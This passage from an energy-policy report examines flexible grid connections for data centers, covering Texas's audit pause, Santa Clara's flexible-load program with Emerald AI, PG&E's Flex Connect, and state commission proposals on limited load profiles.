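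The pause could delay about 300 large data centers, but many other projects fall outside the governor's directive (KERA News, 2026, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*). Policy experts doubted that the audit would do much to curb the industry's growth (Cobler, 2026, *Data center audit lacks specifics*). Some developers welcomed it. By August 10, companies including Skybox Datacenters and the bitcoin miner Mara had committed to the governor's standards, and power companies had endorsed the group studies (Patel, 2026, *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards*).

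Nexithon Technologies writes that Texas "tightened its de facto pause" on September 25, but it gives no source and does not explain what changed, so its claim is weak evidence of a second, stricter order. The August directive is well documented, and at that time ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*).

The reported terms of the pause do not exempt data centers that offer to follow dispatch instructions, so these sites may have to wait alongside those that offer no flexibility. A 75 MW site that eventually connects will still have to accept curtailment in emergencies under Senate Bill 6. If the audit removes duplicate and speculative projects, ERCOT's engineers will have fewer requests to study, and serious applicants could recover some of the lost time.

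### Santa Clara's crowded grid

Nico Procos, who directs Santa Clara's utility, Silicon Valley Power, told California's legislature in his slides *AI Energy Impacts* (Procos, 2026) that the city has 58 data centers within 19.3 square miles, the largest cluster on the West Coast. The utility's peak demand was 746 MW. Data centers use 60% of its electricity and provide 13% of the city's general fund revenue, according to The Silicon Valley Voice's *At SVP, AI Drives Electricity Demand*.

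The transmission lines into Santa Clara limit how much more load the city can serve. In a letter to the state's grid operator, Silicon Valley Power (2024), the city's utility, forecast that its peak demand would rise from 713 MW to 1,368 MW by 2034 and cited a shortage of transmission capacity. The utility is spending $459 million to double its system's capacity, according to the City of Santa Clara (2026).

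New customers also face long studies. Silicon Valley Power's *Facility Interconnection Requirements* allows about 12 months for the utility's planning study and at least 18 more for the state grid operator's study. An applicant can therefore wait two and a half years before construction begins.

In April, the utility announced the pilot with Emerald AI and NVIDIA at a data center of several megawatts. By August it had a voluntary Flexible Load Interconnection Program. SiliconANGLE says the program offers faster and larger connections to data centers that commit to "verified, dispatchable flexibility".

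The utility wants a more targeted way to reduce demand, Procos told The Silicon Valley Voice. If a transmission line goes out of service today, operators can disconnect a whole feeder, the circuit that supplies a group of customers. That might cut off three or four data centers drawing 200 MW when a 50 MW reduction would be enough. Often an employee also has to drive to the substation. Under the program, operators ask each data center for a specific reduction, and Emerald AI's software decides which jobs to slow. The software has no direct connection to the utility's equipment.

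This arrangement keeps a software company out of the grid's control systems, but it makes the utility depend on the data center to respond. If a site fails to cut its load, the utility can still switch off the feeder, though that would also cut power to the site's neighbors.

#### How much power the program could free

Silicon Valley Power's average demand is about 77% of its peak, far above the 53% that Norris and colleagues found in a typical area. Data centers run day and night, so a utility that serves many of them has less idle capacity than one that mostly serves homes. Silicon Valley Power's peak is about 714 MW and its average is 547 MW, a gap of 167 MW. A new 150 MW data center would use most of that gap on average and would have to cut back often.

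Planners hold back some capacity in case a line or power plant fails. More capacity may be available to the program here, because sites that respond quickly could use this reserve the rest of the time. Most of Procos's examples involve such failures. In one, the utility loses a power plant during a July heat wave and needs a 100 MW reduction in demand.

A 100 MW reduction is a large request for one city. If data centers use 60% of an average demand of 547 MW, they draw about 330 MW. If all of them cut their use by 25%, as deep as the cut in Phoenix, they would provide about 82 MW. Reaching 100 MW would therefore require deeper cuts at some sites, probably with batteries or generators. A pilot site of several megawatts can show whether the signals work, but it can't supply much of the 100 MW.

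Sivaram and the utility also describe the program's purpose differently. Sivaram told The Silicon Valley Voice that the utility has no room for more data centers but can give additional capacity to flexible ones. Procos said the program could help the utility meet commitments it has already made and "bridge the gap" until it finishes its expansion. He doesn't expect the program to change the utility's long-term plans. In April, Silicon Valley Power said the pilot would "inform planning for bringing forward phased energization", which means giving a site each stage of its contracted power sooner. Existing customers waiting for the rest of their power may therefore benefit before new ones do.

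The published descriptions of the program don't give a notice period, penalty, total size or maximum number of curtailment hours. They also don't name a data center that has received a larger connection. The most relevant result so far is the California data center's cut this summer, but the size and length of that cut remain unclear.

### Whether Santa Clara was first

Sivaram calls the Santa Clara program "the nation's first flexible-load interconnection program". Emerald AI's own August release also described it as "first-in-the-nation", according to OneStop ESG's *Emerald AI Raises $150M to Turn Data Centers Into Grid-Flexible Assets*. The Silicon Valley Voice says only that the utility is "among the first" to manage data centers' power in real time.

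Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which serves the area around Santa Clara, had earlier developed a similar program, Flex Connect, for customers such as truck-charging depots, whose full demand would overload local equipment for a few hours. Canary Media's *A new way to fix grid bottlenecks for EV charging* explains that such a customer could connect years sooner by using fewer chargers at the peak or supplying some of its own power. Southern California Edison, the main utility around Los Angeles, also started a pilot. Around the end of 2024, PG&E was already considering how to apply the approach to data centers, according to Latitude Media's *PG&E is laying the groundwork for flexible data center interconnection*.

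Flex Connect sends each site a limit that changes with conditions on the grid. As PG&E (2025) explains, these limits are less restrictive than ones based on long-term forecasts, which have to allow for the worst case. Under a forecast-based limit, a depot that could safely draw 5 MW on most nights might have to stay below 2 MW all year because of a few August evenings.

Martucci (2026) reports in *PG&E sees rising interest in 'customer-driven' flexible interconnection pilot* that the program now lets larger customers on the distribution network start service in months instead of the "several years" needed for a firm connection. This is better evidence of time saved than Santa Clara has published. But most data centers above 20 MW connect to the transmission network, where reductions in demand have to be larger and a failure would affect more people.

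Santa Clara could be the first American city utility with a connection program specifically for flexible data centers, but it was not the first utility to connect customers sooner in return for flexibility. SPP's conditional service for large loads also opened in July, a month before Emerald AI announced the Santa Clara program.

PG&E has also reduced delays without asking customers to cut their power use. It faces more than 10 GW of requests from data centers and other very large customers, so it published where its network had room and steered applicants away from a congested corridor around San Jose. Chelle Izzi, its chief commercial officer, said in Saxena (2026), *A California Utility, Its Grid Operator and Google on AI Power Demand*, that about 80% of applications are now in places with capacity. A developer who can build elsewhere may do better in one of those places than with a flexible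 connection in Santa Clara. Izzi added that PG&E can't hire transmission planners fast enough, and neither approach removes the delay this causes.

### What state commissions have decided

In June, the Texas commission made the clearest state decision of 2026 on how to study large loads. It approved the process a controllable data center would go through, but that approval alone did not give flexible applicants an earlier connection date.

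California's commission has addressed flexibility more directly in a proposed decision on "limited load profiles," in which a customer agrees in advance to keep its draw below set levels at different times. For example, a customer that wants 10 MW might accept 6 MW on summer evenings, and the utility could then connect it without upgrading equipment that is full only at those times. The profile is simpler than Flex Connect because the limits don't change from day to day, but it leaves capacity unused on evenings when the equipment could carry more.

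The proposal would require investor-owned utilities to provide the values for these profiles. It also includes a "safe harbor" for customers whose control equipment meets certain conditions. In its comments, Emerald AI asked the commission to confirm that software can qualify if the utility has verified that it limits the load. The company has an interest in the outcome because it sells such software. Its request is reasonable for a site that has passed a realistic test, but a separate hardware limiter still works when the software crashes. The proposal takes effect only if the commissioners adopt it, and they can change it first.

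In September, the House passed a bill that would encourage more states to write tariffs for large loads, according to Nexithon Technologies.

### What each body can promise a developer

| | City utility | State commission | Grid operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it controls | Its own lines, substations and retail contracts | Retail rates and terms of the utilities it regulates | Regional studies, dispatch and the wholesale market |
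| What it can promise | Extra megawatts at a particular substation | The same terms and penalties for all similar customers | Use of regional lines whenever they have room |
| What it cannot promise | Enough regional transmission or generation | That the equipment will be ready on time | Local construction or, outside Texas, retail terms |

A city utility can move quickly because the city council sets its rates and the utility itself runs the lines and signs the contract. Silicon Valley Power, for example, went from announcing a pilot to offering a program in about four months. But it still depends on PG&E's neighboring transmission network and on the state grid operator's studies, so it can promise only as much power as those lines can deliver.

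A state commission can give a lender firmer assurance by approving a curtailment cap or a penalty that binds the utility. It can also require the utility to offer the same terms to a factory or a hospital. In *Data centers don't need special treatment to get power faster*, Madaeni (2026) argues for a clearer path for any project that makes its demand more predictable, controllable and financially secure. Madaeni heads Verse, a company with its own interest in the market. Even so, a rule open to any such project would be easier to defend against claims of discrimination than one written for data centers.

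Grid operators can offer the most capacity because they manage whole regions, but outside Texas their offer has to fit with a state-regulated retail contract. ERCOT and the Texas commission can settle both the offer and the contract under one state's law, so Texas could make a more complete offer than PJM or Santa Clara. As the August pause showed, though, developers may spend years preparing a site under rules that a governor can suspend within days.
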